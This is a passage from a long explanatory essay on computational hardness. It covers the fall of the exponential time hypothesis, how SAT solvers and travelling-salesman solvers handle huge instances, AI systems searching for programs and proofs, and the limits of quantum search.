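The smallest of these inputs has about 2.7 × 10^126 conditions. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store more than 10^46 conditions. By Lloyd's estimate, all the matter in the universe could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, too few even to write the formula down. For general 3-SAT, the number of variables has about 2.6 billion digits, and printing it would fill almost 3,000 books of 300 pages.

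These figures come from a preprint that Majdoddin wrote with the help of Anthropic's Claude models. The figures for general formulas and for OpenAI's algorithm are estimates. All of them use only the largest term in the running time, so the true crossover sizes could be larger. Another researcher independently obtained 2^33,858, and Dias and Lima reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's algorithm. For formulas with at most a few conditions per variable, the proof guarantees an advantage over exhaustive search only once the number of variables and conditions is more than a billion digits long in binary.

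### Why better engineering won't close the gap

Majdoddin's improvements reduced one crossover size from 2^33,858 to 2^420 within days of the announcement, but the main obstacle to making the algorithm practical is how slowly its efficiency improves as the network grows.

Majdoddin compares algorithms for the network problem by writing their running time as 2^(eS), where S is again the total number of bits on the strings. Exhaustive search has e = 1. Translating a general 3-SAT formula into a network adds so many bits that an algorithm needs an e of roughly 1/10,000 or lower to beat the best older methods.

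Each level of Anthropic's algorithm divides e by about √2 but squares the number of groups, K. Two levels therefore halve e and raise K to the fourth power. If the process starts with 16 groups, halving e takes 65,536 groups, dividing it by four takes about 2 × 10^19, and dividing it by eight takes about 10^77. A formula needs at least as many conditions as groups, so it soon becomes impossibly large.

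The square root in the running time arises because e falls roughly as 1/√(log K). Ignoring other constants, reaching e = 1/10,000 would take 2^(10^8) groups. If e fell as 1/√K instead, 10^8 groups would be enough, and a real computer could store a network of that size in some compact form. Improving the algorithm's constants doesn't change the first rate of decline into the second.

Majdoddin also proved that e cannot fall faster than 1/log2 K for a family of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and all the improved versions in the preprint. No algorithm in this family can beat the older methods on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The proof does not cover constructions that link three or more merged groups at once. Majdoddin argues that a practical version would need such a construction, but nobody has found one, and finding one would not be enough to make the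 algorithm practical.

OpenAI's algorithm does not belong to this family, and its main problem is the size of its constants. Even with improvements that Majdoddin considers justified but has not proved, its crossover size would be about 2^370,000.

### What survives without the ETH

Many of the old results need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, recommend replacing the ETH with the SH, which is nine years older. They proved that the SH is equivalent to the "Weak ETH", a hypothesis others had proposed that no method can solve 3-SAT in only 2^(n^(1−e)) steps for any fixed e above zero. The October algorithms don't violate it, because the n log log n / √(log n) in their exponent eventually exceeds n^(1−e) for every such e.

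The argument about delivery tours shows why so many bounds still hold under the SH. A tour method that took 2^(N^0.49) steps would solve formulas in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which the SH rules out just as the ETH did. Only bounds that depend on finer distinctions between running times are lost. For example, the ETH rules out a tour method that takes 2^(√N/log N) steps, but the SH does not.

The next table gives some of these bounds. A method takes 2^x steps, and the entries show which values of x each conjecture excludes.

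| Problem | Excluded by the ETH | Excluded by the SH |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | Any x that grows more slowly than n | n^0.999 or any lower power |
| Colouring n points with three colours | Any x that grows more slowly than n | n^0.999 or any lower power |
| Shortest tour of n cities on a flat map | Any x that grows more slowly than √n | n^0.499 or any lower power |
| Clique with one point from each row of a k-by-k grid | Any x that grows more slowly than k log k | k^0.999 or any lower power |

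The last row of the table shows that the lost distinctions can matter. A grid with 20 rows of 20 points has 20^20, or about 10^26, ways to choose one point from each row. The ETH implied that no method could do much better than trying them all as the grid grew. The SH would allow a method that takes 4^k steps for k rows, or only about 10^12 for 20 rows.

Szeider proposes keeping the old bound for this problem as a separate conjecture. The October algorithms don't refute it, because the obvious translations of the grid problem into a satisfiability problem produce too many variables or overly long conditions. A translation that makes the problem even slightly larger can cancel out the small saving. Exponential algorithms are therefore still worth improving. For example, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) describes a method for connecting n points with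 a tree that has as many leaves as possible. It takes about 1.6991^n steps, compared with 1.8619^n for the best older method that uses a modest amount of memory.

Molter recovers many of the old bounds from an assumption weaker than the ETH. It concerns the search for a clique, a set of k points that are all joined to each other, in a graph with n points. Trying every set of k points takes about n^k steps, so the power of n rises with k. The assumption is that no method can keep this power fixed for all k, even if its number of steps is also multiplied by a factor, however large, that depends only on k. Molter proves seven new lower bounds from this assumption, and in six of them the exponent grows at the same rate as under the ETH. The seven bounds rule out a faster method only if it is also possible to calculate how large an input must be before the method achieves a given saving.

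None of these replacements has a proof either. Brunner and colleagues discuss which assumptions could take over if the SH also fails.

### What the fall of the ETH means for search

Confidence in the ETH came largely from decades of failure to find a better algorithm. The belief that P and NP differ relies partly on the same kind of evidence, so its supporters have some reason to be less certain. But a polynomial-time algorithm would be a far greater advance than the October algorithms, whose exponents are only slightly smaller than n. Experts had also disagreed about the ETH. Williams told AFP he felt vindicated, whereas Paturi was surprised.

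AI models found both of the October algorithms, and an AGI could look for new methods too. A proof that a problem is hard would still hold, but people's failure to find a fast method is weaker evidence that the problem will stay out of an AGI's reach.

Still, the new algorithms don't make any formula that a computer could store easier to solve. Anthropic's paper states this about its own result, and Impagliazzo expects almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the algorithms don't directly break any existing encryption system, and OpenAI told Williams it had checked this and was reasonably confident of it.

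The conjectures also don't imply that formulas of realistic size are hard. The SH could be true even if an algorithm solved formulas with n variables in 2^(n/(log2 n)^2) steps. Such an algorithm would transform planning and design, because formulas with 10,000 variables would take about 10^17 steps, which an H100 chip could perform in around two minutes.

Williams thinks the result could lead to much more efficient computing in many areas. A practical algorithm has followed an impractical one before. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, a standard method of planning, but it was too slow to be useful. Five years later, Narendra Karmarkar found a different one that worked well in practice. A practical successor to the October algorithms would also need a new idea, and none of the conjectures in use rules one out.

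## How very large search problems are solved in practice

Computers often solve very large instances of NP-hard problems exactly. In 2016, three researchers settled a question with 2^7825 candidate answers in about two days of computing. All the matter in the observable universe could have checked only about 2^398 candidates since the Big Bang, by Lloyd's estimate. The researchers succeeded because their problem had structure that a program could use, and without structure no search method does better than random guessing.

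### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if a search method does unusually well on one class of problems, it must do correspondingly badly on others. In their setting, there is a finite set of candidates and a function f that gives each candidate a score. The method knows nothing about f except the scores of the candidates it has already checked, and it never checks the same candidate twice. After m checks, it has a list of scores, d. For any two such methods a and b, any m and any list d,

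Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where each sum runs over all possible functions f, and P is the probability that the method obtains the list d. Averaged over all functions, every method therefore performs equally well, and none beats picking candidates at random.

To see why, suppose there are three candidates and every score is 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions. Whichever candidate a method checks first will score 1 in four of these functions and 0 in the other four. If it scores 1, four functions remain, and whichever candidate the method checks next will score 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two. The first score doesn't help predict the second, because every combination of unseen scores is still possible.

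The No Free Lunch theorem would rule out a machine that is good at search in general only if all functions were equally likely, a condition that Wolpert's later essay *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes explicit. Real problems don't meet this condition. For a plan with 300 yes/no choices, a typical function gives each of the 2 × 10^90 plans a score unrelated to the others, and writing the function down would take at least 2 × 10^90 bits. Any problem that fits on a computer has a far shorter description. In real problems, similar candidates also tend to have similar scores. For example, swapping two neighbouring stops on a delivery tour usually changes its length only a little, so a search can look for better tours near a good one.

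Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that when all functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another function in the set. The set of delivery-tour problems is not closed, because some shuffles would make an absurd zigzag the shortest tour, which is impossible on any map. Closed sets are also extremely rare. With ten candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are about 1.8 × 10^308 non-empty sets of functions, and only 2,047 of them are closed. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) adds that practical methods often check the same candidate more than once, which also breaks the theorem's conditions.

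The theorem therefore doesn't limit how well a machine can search in the real world. But it implies that a successful method must suit the problems it is used on, whether a person designed it for them or the machine learned what they have in common.

### How a satisfiability solver works

A satisfiability solver is a program that decides whether a formula, such as a 3-SAT instance, has a solution. Chip designers use solvers to check circuits for errors. The most common type tries a value for a variable, works out what follows, and adds a new condition whenever the values it has tried lead to a contradiction.

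Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, give a small example with four variables:

1. a is true, or b is true, or c is false;
2. a is false, or b is false, or c is true;
3. b is true, or c is true, or d is false;
4. b is false, or c is false, or d is true;
5. a is true, or c is true, or d is true;
6. a is false, or c is false, or d is false;
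7. a is false, or b is true, or d is true;
8. a is true, or b is false, or d is false.

A solver might deal with it like this:

- **Choose.** Guess that a is true. This doesn't force any other value, so guess that b is true as well.
- **Propagate.** Condition 2 now forces c to be true, and condition 6 forces d to be false. But these values break condition 4.
- **Learn.** The values of c and d followed from the two guesses, so a and b can't both be true. Add this as condition 9: a is false, or b is false.
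- **Jump back.** Keep the guess about a and withdraw the one about b. Condition 9 forces b to be false, condition 7 forces d to be true, and condition 3 forces c to be true. This breaks condition 6. The only guess left was that a is true, so a must be false.
- **Repeat.** With a false, guess that b is true. Condition 8 forces d to be false and condition 5 forces c to be true, which breaks condition 4. So b must be false too.
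- **Finish.** With a and b both false, condition 1 forces c to be false and condition 5 forces d to be true, which breaks condition 3. There are no guesses left to withdraw, so the formula has no solution.

Three guesses were enough to rule out all 16 candidates. The savings can be much greater in a large formula. Suppose the solver had guessed the values of 20 other variables after guessing a and before guessing b. Condition 9 contains none of them, so the solver could jump back to its guess about a. It would also never again try a and b together, whatever the values of the other 20 variables, so it would avoid repeating the same mistake up to a million times.

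The learned conditions also form a proof. A separate program can check that each one follows from those before it, so nobody has to trust the solver. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, planning problems translated into satisfiability problems can be solvable even with millions of variables and conditions.

### Colouring the Pythagorean triples

Three whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a^2 + b^2 = c^2, as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether it is possible to colour every whole number red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour. Heule and colleagues proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are 2^7825, or about 3.6 × 10^2355, ways to colour the larger set. The proof went as follows:

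1. Give each number a variable that is true for red and false for blue. For each triple, add one condition that at least one member is red and another that at least one is blue.
2. If a number belongs to only one triple, drop that triple, because one can always colour that number last. Repeating this left only 3,745 numbers to colour. Swapping the two colours makes no difference, so the researchers also fixed the colour of the number 2,520.
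3. Split the problem into a million cases, each of which fixes the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers. To choose a number for splitting, a program tried out both colours and measured how much each one simplified the formula.
4. Split each case again, which produced billions of smaller ones, and give them to a solver. The solver could reuse conditions it had learned in one small case when it moved on to the next.

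The computation took about 35,000 processor hours, shared among 800 processors. If each processor did ten billion operations per second, the total was around 10^18 operations, which would be enough to try every combination of only 60 yes/no choices.

The researchers estimated that the work would take around 300,000 hours with the program's standard rule for choosing numbers in step 3. They cut this by almost nine-tenths by adjusting the rule to suit these formulas, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest.

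The full proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program needed about 16,000 processor hours to check it. No person could read it, though its last step is easy to follow. There are at least 2^1567 valid colourings of the numbers up to 7,824, and in every one, 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour and 625 and 7,800 have the other. But 5,180^2 + 5,865^2 and 625^2 + 7,800^2 both equal 7,825^2, so 7,825 can't have either colour, and none of these colourings can be extended to include it.

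### Finding the shortest tour

Computers can usually find an excellent delivery tour fairly quickly by making small changes to an existing one, such as replacing a few links with shorter ones. Proving that no tour is shorter takes much more work. The standard method, called branch and cut, uses linear programming, which efficiently finds the lowest total that satisfies a list of simple arithmetic rules:

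1. **Relax the problem.** Give every link between two cities a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses it. Require the values of the links at each city to add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves every city once. Then find the lowest total length that these rules allow. Every tour obeys the rules, so no tour can be shorter than this.
2. **Cut.** The result is usually not a tour. It might consist of two separate loops, or use half of a link. Add a rule that every tour obeys but this result breaks. For separate loops, the rule is that the links leading out of any group of cities must add up to at least 2. Each new rule can raise the lower limit on the length.
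3. **Branch.** When new rules no longer help much, pick a link and consider separately the tours that use it and the tours that don't.
4. **Discard.** If the lower limit for a branch is no better than the best tour already found, drop the whole branch.

A single calculation can therefore eliminate an enormous number of tours. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes a walk to 81,998 bars in South Korea. The number of possible tours has more than 367,000 digits. In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun, an expert on such problems, took about a day to find a tour that later proved to be the shortest. The proof took three months and about 44 years of processor time, but the search had only 2,121 branches. A similar proof for 49,687 British pubs, finished in 2018, needed 557,271 branches and about 250 years of processor time. The researchers had since changed their methods to keep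 the search small, though they weren't sure whether they had also been lucky with the Korean map.

The best-known record is a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip, which researchers proved to be the shortest possible in 2006. The University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* reports a proof for 109,399 stars, but adds that the British pubs were much harder. The same group also solved a set of 119,614 stars, which splits into two separate problems. For still larger sets, researchers have tours known to be close to the shortest. The table combines these results with figures from the University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* and *World TSP*.

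| Tour | Number of stops | How much longer than the shortest tour it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Bars in South Korea | 81,998 | Not at all |
| Points on a computer chip | 85,900 | Not at all |
| Stars with known distances | 109,399 | Not at all |
| Cities and towns of the world | 1,904,711 | 0.047% |
| Stars in an early catalogue from the Gaia space telescope | 2,079,471 | 0.00074% |
| Stars in a later Gaia catalogue | 1,331,906,450 | 0.38% |

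The true errors may be much smaller, because the gap also depends on how close the lower limit is to the optimum. In October 2025 Yuichi Nagata found a world tour 44 metres shorter than the previous record, in a total of 7.5 million kilometres. The lower limit for that problem dates from 2007.

The number of stops does not reliably predict how hard a problem is to solve. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a tour of 33,708 places in Burma that still has not been proved optimal, although it is at most 0.031 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour.

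Better methods account for much of the progress on the travelling salesman problem. In 1954 the largest solved instance had 49 cities. When Gerhard Reinelt published a standard collection of test problems in 1995, he expected the large ones to remain a challenge for years. All of them now have proven optimal solutions, which Heidelberg University's *Optimal solutions for symmetric TSPs* attributes to "enormous algorithmic progress".

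### Solving a game and playing it well

Checkers (draughts on an eight-by-eight board) has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their computers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the correct result for each of the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and forwards from the start until they reached those positions. The project took 18 years but needed only about 10^14 calculations, one for every five million positions. A proof that a player can always draw needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so it can leave out the player's other options.

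Go has about 2 × 10^170 positions, and nobody has solved it on the full board. Even so, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It has a neural network that looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. To choose a move, the program works like this:

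1. Starting from the current position, follow a line of play, preferring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good results so far, or that the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a new position, ask the network who is likely to win, and use the answer to update the estimates for all the moves that led there.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, then play the move that the search has tried most often.

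During training, AlphaZero's network learns to predict the moves that the search favors and the results of the games. As its predictions improve, so does the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

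These programs are not guaranteed to play well in every position, and heuristics that work in ordinary games can fail badly against an opponent who looks for the exceptions. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by exploiting the program's misjudgement of large ring-shaped groups of stones. The opponent was otherwise weak, and people could learn to use the same method.

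### Trading training for search

A game-playing program can become stronger by training for longer or by searching for longer before each move. In 2021 Andy Jones measured how far one can replace the other, using small AlphaZero-style programs that played Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells to connect opposite sides of the board. Ten times as much training allowed a program to play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. This stopped working once the program was hardly searching at all.

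Jones also varied the size of the board from three cells on each side to nine. Each extra row and column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven. Going from an eight-by-eight board to a nine-by-nine one multiplies the number of ways to fill the cells or leave them empty by 3^17, or about 130 million. The computing power needed still grew exponentially with the width of the board, but far more slowly than the search space.

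Similarly, language models often give better answers if they work on a question for longer or try it several times. This helps most when a computer can check the answers automatically and discard the bad ones.

### Searching for programs and proofs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to search for better computer programs. It begins with a working program and a way to score it. The models suggest changes, a computer runs and scores the new versions, and the best ones become starting points for further changes. There are 10^2000 ways to write 1,000 characters using 100 possible symbols, and nearly all of them are useless as programs. The language models have learned from human code which changes are likely to make sense, so the search can skip most of the useless ones.

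AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64, and a method based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969 needs 49. Genewein and colleagues also mention AlphaEvolve's improvements to circuits on production chips. DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. But a better score doesn't prove that an answer is the best possible, and the method works only on problems where a computer can score each attempt.

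Computers can also check candidate proofs if they are written in a formal language such as Lean. Several AI companies have announced proofs of open problems, but usually without revealing how often their models failed. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

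Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested AI models on open conjectures and counted the failures. Paul Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians of the twentieth century, left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about them, picked the 68 he considered the most interesting and difficult for the models to prove or disprove in Lean. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

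A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures within the budget, and the other four models tested settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution cost roughly $10,000, including failed attempts. They then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it settled three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
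|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, but other sets can have a smaller maximum. For example, 3, 5, 6, 7 also works, and its maximum is smaller than that of 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that the largest number can fall below any fixed fraction of 2^n if n is large enough.

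All the attempts together cost over $220,000, roughly 11 times the $20,000 or so spent on the main test, and raised the number of solutions from two to five. Most of the remaining conjectures had between two and five attempts, 172 in total, and every one failed. The extra attempts weren't systematic, so they give only a rough idea of the benefit of more computing.

The test may underestimate the models' mathematical ability, because they also have to write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

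The results also went out of date quickly. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month, which were not part of the test or subject to its fixed budget.

### Small problems that remain hard

Some small problems have very little structure that a solver can use. The standard example is random 3-SAT, in which a computer generates a formula by picking the three variables in each condition at random and deciding by coin toss whether each should be true or false. The difficulty depends on the number of conditions per variable. If this ratio is well below 4.27, almost every large formula has many solutions and a solver can easily find one. If it is far above 4.27, almost none has a solution, and contradictions tend to appear after fewer guesses.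 The hardest formulas have ratios close to 4.27, where about half have a solution.

The average number of solutions is misleading here. Each condition rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and 4.27n conditions has 2^n × (7/8)^(4.27n) solutions on average. For 300 variables, this is about 10^16, but about half of the formulas have no solutions. A few formulas with huge numbers of solutions raise the average.

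Special methods can sometimes find a solution to a very large random formula when one exists. In 2002 the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a method that could handle formulas with about a million variables and a ratio of clauses to variables near 4.2. Proving that a random formula has no solution is much harder. Near the threshold, solvers can do this only for several hundred variables, although they can handle some industrial formulas with millions.

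The solvers described above learn each new condition by combining earlier ones with a simple rule called resolution. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that, for typical random formulas without a solution, every resolution proof that no solution exists is exponentially long. Better guesses can't help, because even the shortest such proof is too long. An AGI would need a different kind of reasoning, and the theorem leaves open whether a fast one exists.

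Another example is the Ramsey number R(5,5), the smallest number of people such that any group of that size includes five who all know one another or five who are all strangers. In 2024 Vigleik Angeltveit and Brendan McKay lowered the upper limit to 46, while the lower limit has been 43 since 1989. To find out whether R(5,5) is 43, one would have to consider every way 43 people could be acquainted. They form 903 pairs, so the problem has only 903 yes/no variables, about a quarter of the number left in the Pythagorean triples problem.

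But the conditions narrow the search much less. Once two numbers in a Pythagorean triple have the same colour, the third must have the other colour. A group of five people contains ten pairs, and the last pair is forced only when the other nine are all the same. The people are also interchangeable, so a solver can run into the same dead end in up to 6 × 10^52 forms, one for each way of rearranging 43 people. Researchers have ways to avoid much of this repetition, but so far they haven't been enough to solve the problem.

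### Why AlphaFold does not contradict the hardness of protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its function depends largely on that shape. If each of the 198 main bond angles in a chain of 100 amino acids could take three values, there would be about 3 × 10^94 possible shapes. In 1998 two groups of researchers proved that folding is NP-hard in a simplified model, which places the amino acids on a grid and divides them into those that avoid water and those that don't. The problem is to find the fold in which as many water-avoiding amino acids as possible touch each other. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam, who used protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially difficult.

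In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international test with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. This is consistent with the hardness proof, which covers every chain that the model allows, including chains that encode a difficult formula. Living things use a highly selected set of chains, because evolution tends to eliminate proteins that can't settle into their working shape quickly and reliably. Such proteins would usually be useless or harmful. Aaronson made this point in 2005, and added that a protein built to encode a hard problem might get stuck in the wrong shape, as the soap film does.

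Natural proteins don't always reach their lowest-energy state. Prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, are thought to be more stable than the normal form of the protein, yet healthy proteins keep that form for a long time. Predicting the shape a protein takes in a cell is therefore a different task from finding its lowest-energy shape.

AlphaFold also had information that the worst-case problem leaves out. Its designers trained it on about 170,000 known structures, and it compares each new protein with related ones from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, where this evidence is missing.

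## What quantum computers and unusual physics would add

A quantum program that can only test candidates needs about √N tests to search N of them. Searching all 2 × 10^90 plans with 300 yes/no choices would therefore take about 10^45 tests. Popular accounts often claim that a quantum computer tries every answer at once, but it cannot also pick out the right one in a single step. Speedups much larger than the square root are possible, but only for problems with the right kind of structure.

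### Why trying every answer at once is not enough

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Physicists describe the state of n qubits with 2^n numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability that a measurement will produce its string.

A quantum computer can put its qubits into an equal combination of all 2^n candidates and run a test on the whole combination in one pass. A measurement then produces one candidate at random, along with its test result, which is no better than picking a candidate at random and testing it on an ordinary computer. A cleverer measurement can't read out all the results, because Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that n qubits can yield at most n bits of stored information. For example, measuring 300 qubits yields at most 300 bits, even though their state has 2 × 10^90 amplitudes.

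Aaronson considered a more favorable case, in which a quantum computer starts with a state that would take exponential time to prepare. Even if this state encoded the solutions to every 3-SAT formula of a certain length, a measurement could extract only a tiny part of them. He proved that no such state of polynomial size makes search fast for a program that can only test candidate solutions.

Quantum computers gain their advantage from interference. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other out. A good quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

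### Grover's algorithm

In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to do this for any search in which a program can recognise a solution. Suppose there are four candidates, A to D, and only C is a solution:

1. Give each candidate an amplitude of 1/2, which makes all four equally likely.
2. Run the test on the combination, and reverse the sign of the amplitude of any candidate that passes. The amplitudes are now 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2. The probabilities haven't changed.
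3. Reflect every amplitude about the average, which is 1/4. An amplitude of 1/2 is 1/4 above the average, so it moves to 1/4 below, which is 0. The amplitude of C is 3/4 below the average, so it moves to 3/4 above, which is 1.
4. Measure the qubits. The result is C with certainty.

This takes one test, while an ordinary search needs 2.25 tests on average to identify the solution.

With more candidates, the computer repeats steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√N times. For a million candidates, the amplitude of the solution starts at 1/1,000, grows by about 2/1,000 in each of the early rounds, and is almost exactly 1 after 785 rounds. An ordinary search would need 500,000 tests on average. The quantum computer has to stop then, because another 785 rounds would bring the amplitude back to almost zero.

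### Why no quantum search can do better

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that every quantum algorithm needs on the order of √N tests if it can only test candidates. They obtained this result before Grover found his algorithm, and published it in 1997. The idea of the proof is to hide the solution where the algorithm looks least:

1. Run the algorithm on N candidates, none of which is a solution. In each test, the probabilities of the candidates add up to at most 1. Over T tests, they add up to at most T, so at least one candidate has a total of no more than T/N.
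2. Make that candidate the solution and run the algorithm again. Each test now changes the state by at most twice the candidate's amplitude.
3. The squares of these T amplitudes add up to at most T/N, so the amplitudes themselves add up to at most T/√N. Quantum operations never enlarge the difference between two states, so the two runs end in states that differ by at most 2T/√N.
4. If T is much smaller than √N, the final states are almost identical, and no measurement can reliably tell whether there was a solution.

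The theorem leaves open whether a quantum algorithm could solve 3-SAT much faster by using the structure of the formula. Nobody has found a quantum algorithm that solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, or proved that none exists.

### What a square root is worth

Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps, so it covers about twice as many yes/no choices as an ordinary search in the same number of steps. Lloyd's estimate of 10^120 operations for the observable universe would be enough for an ordinary search over 398 choices, or for 797 with Grover's algorithm if each round took one operation.

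But this comparison is too generous, because each round of Grover's algorithm starts from the result of the one before, while Lloyd's total comes from an enormous number of particles working at the same time. If 100 quantum computers share a search, each searches a hundredth of the candidates and needs a tenth as many rounds, so the search is only ten times faster. The table shows the size of this effect.

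| How the 10^120 operations are organised | Yes/no choices covered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary exhaustive search | 398 |
| Grover's algorithm, with all rounds in one sequence | 797 |
| Grover's algorithm on many machines, each with one round per Planck time | 601 |
| Grover's algorithm on many machines, each with 10^20 rounds per second | 523 |

Most physicists consider the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^(-44) seconds, to be the shortest meaningful time. The 10^20 rounds per second correspond to the limit for ordinary matter that follows from Bremermann's conjecture.

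Cryptographic keys show the same effect on a smaller scale. Finding a 256-bit key would take about 2.7 × 10^38 rounds, so a quantum computer performing a billion rounds per second would need more than 8 × 10^21 years.

### Slow and unreliable qubits

Real qubits make errors far more often than transistors do. To correct these errors, engineers spread the information in one reliable qubit over hundreds or thousands of physical ones, which the machine must measure repeatedly. This makes each reliable operation far slower than one on an ordinary chip.

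Suppose that testing a candidate takes 10 milliseconds on a quantum computer and 100 nanoseconds on an ordinary processor, so each quantum test is 100,000 times slower. Leaving out small factors, the quantum computer needs only √N tests to search N candidates, so it catches up when √N reaches 100,000. At that point there are ten billion candidates, and the search takes either machine about 17 minutes. But an ordinary search is easy to divide among many processors. Against a million of them, the quantum computer catches up only in searches that take about 32 years.

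Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google made such comparisons in 2021 using detailed designs for error correction. They concluded that a quadratic speed-up, which reduces the number of steps to its square root, would not give early error-corrected machines an advantage, even if reliable operations became more than ten times faster. Algorithms that reduce the number of steps to its fourth root looked much more practical.

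In 2020 Yuval Sanders, Babbush and others studied a quantum version of simulated annealing, a heuristic that makes random changes to a candidate and accepts changes for the worse less often as it goes on. On favourable assumptions, the quantum version would need a day and a million physical qubits to solve a problem that the ordinary version solves in about four minutes on one processor. In 2023 Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer compared a hypothetical machine with 10,000 error-corrected qubits to a single Nvidia chip, and also found that a quadratic speed-up was not enough for a practical advantage.

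Grover's method can also speed up some algorithms that are already better than exhaustive search. If a randomised algorithm succeeds with probability p in each attempt, a quantum computer needs only about 1/√p attempts instead of 1/p. The 3-SAT method that takes about 1.307^n steps is one such algorithm. For 300 variables, its 8 × 10^34 steps would fall to about 3 × 10^17, which would still take 90 million years at 10 milliseconds per step. Faster qubits could reduce this a great deal, so the obstacle is engineering rather than a law of physics.

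### Structure that interference can use

Shor's factoring algorithm gives far more than a square-root speedup because it looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders of the powers of 7 after division by 15. These remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 7^2 is 49. The numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively.

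For a number with hundreds of digits, the repeating pattern of remainders is far too long for an ordinary computer to write out. A quantum computer prepares a combination of many powers and their remainders, then applies the quantum Fourier transform. Amplitudes for the wrong lengths are out of phase and cancel, so a measurement reveals information about the pattern's true length.

Estimates of the quantum hardware needed to factor large numbers have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number, a common size in cryptography, in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. In November 2025 Aaronson called it a "live possibility" that an error-corrected quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election, though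 a first demonstration might factor only a very small number.

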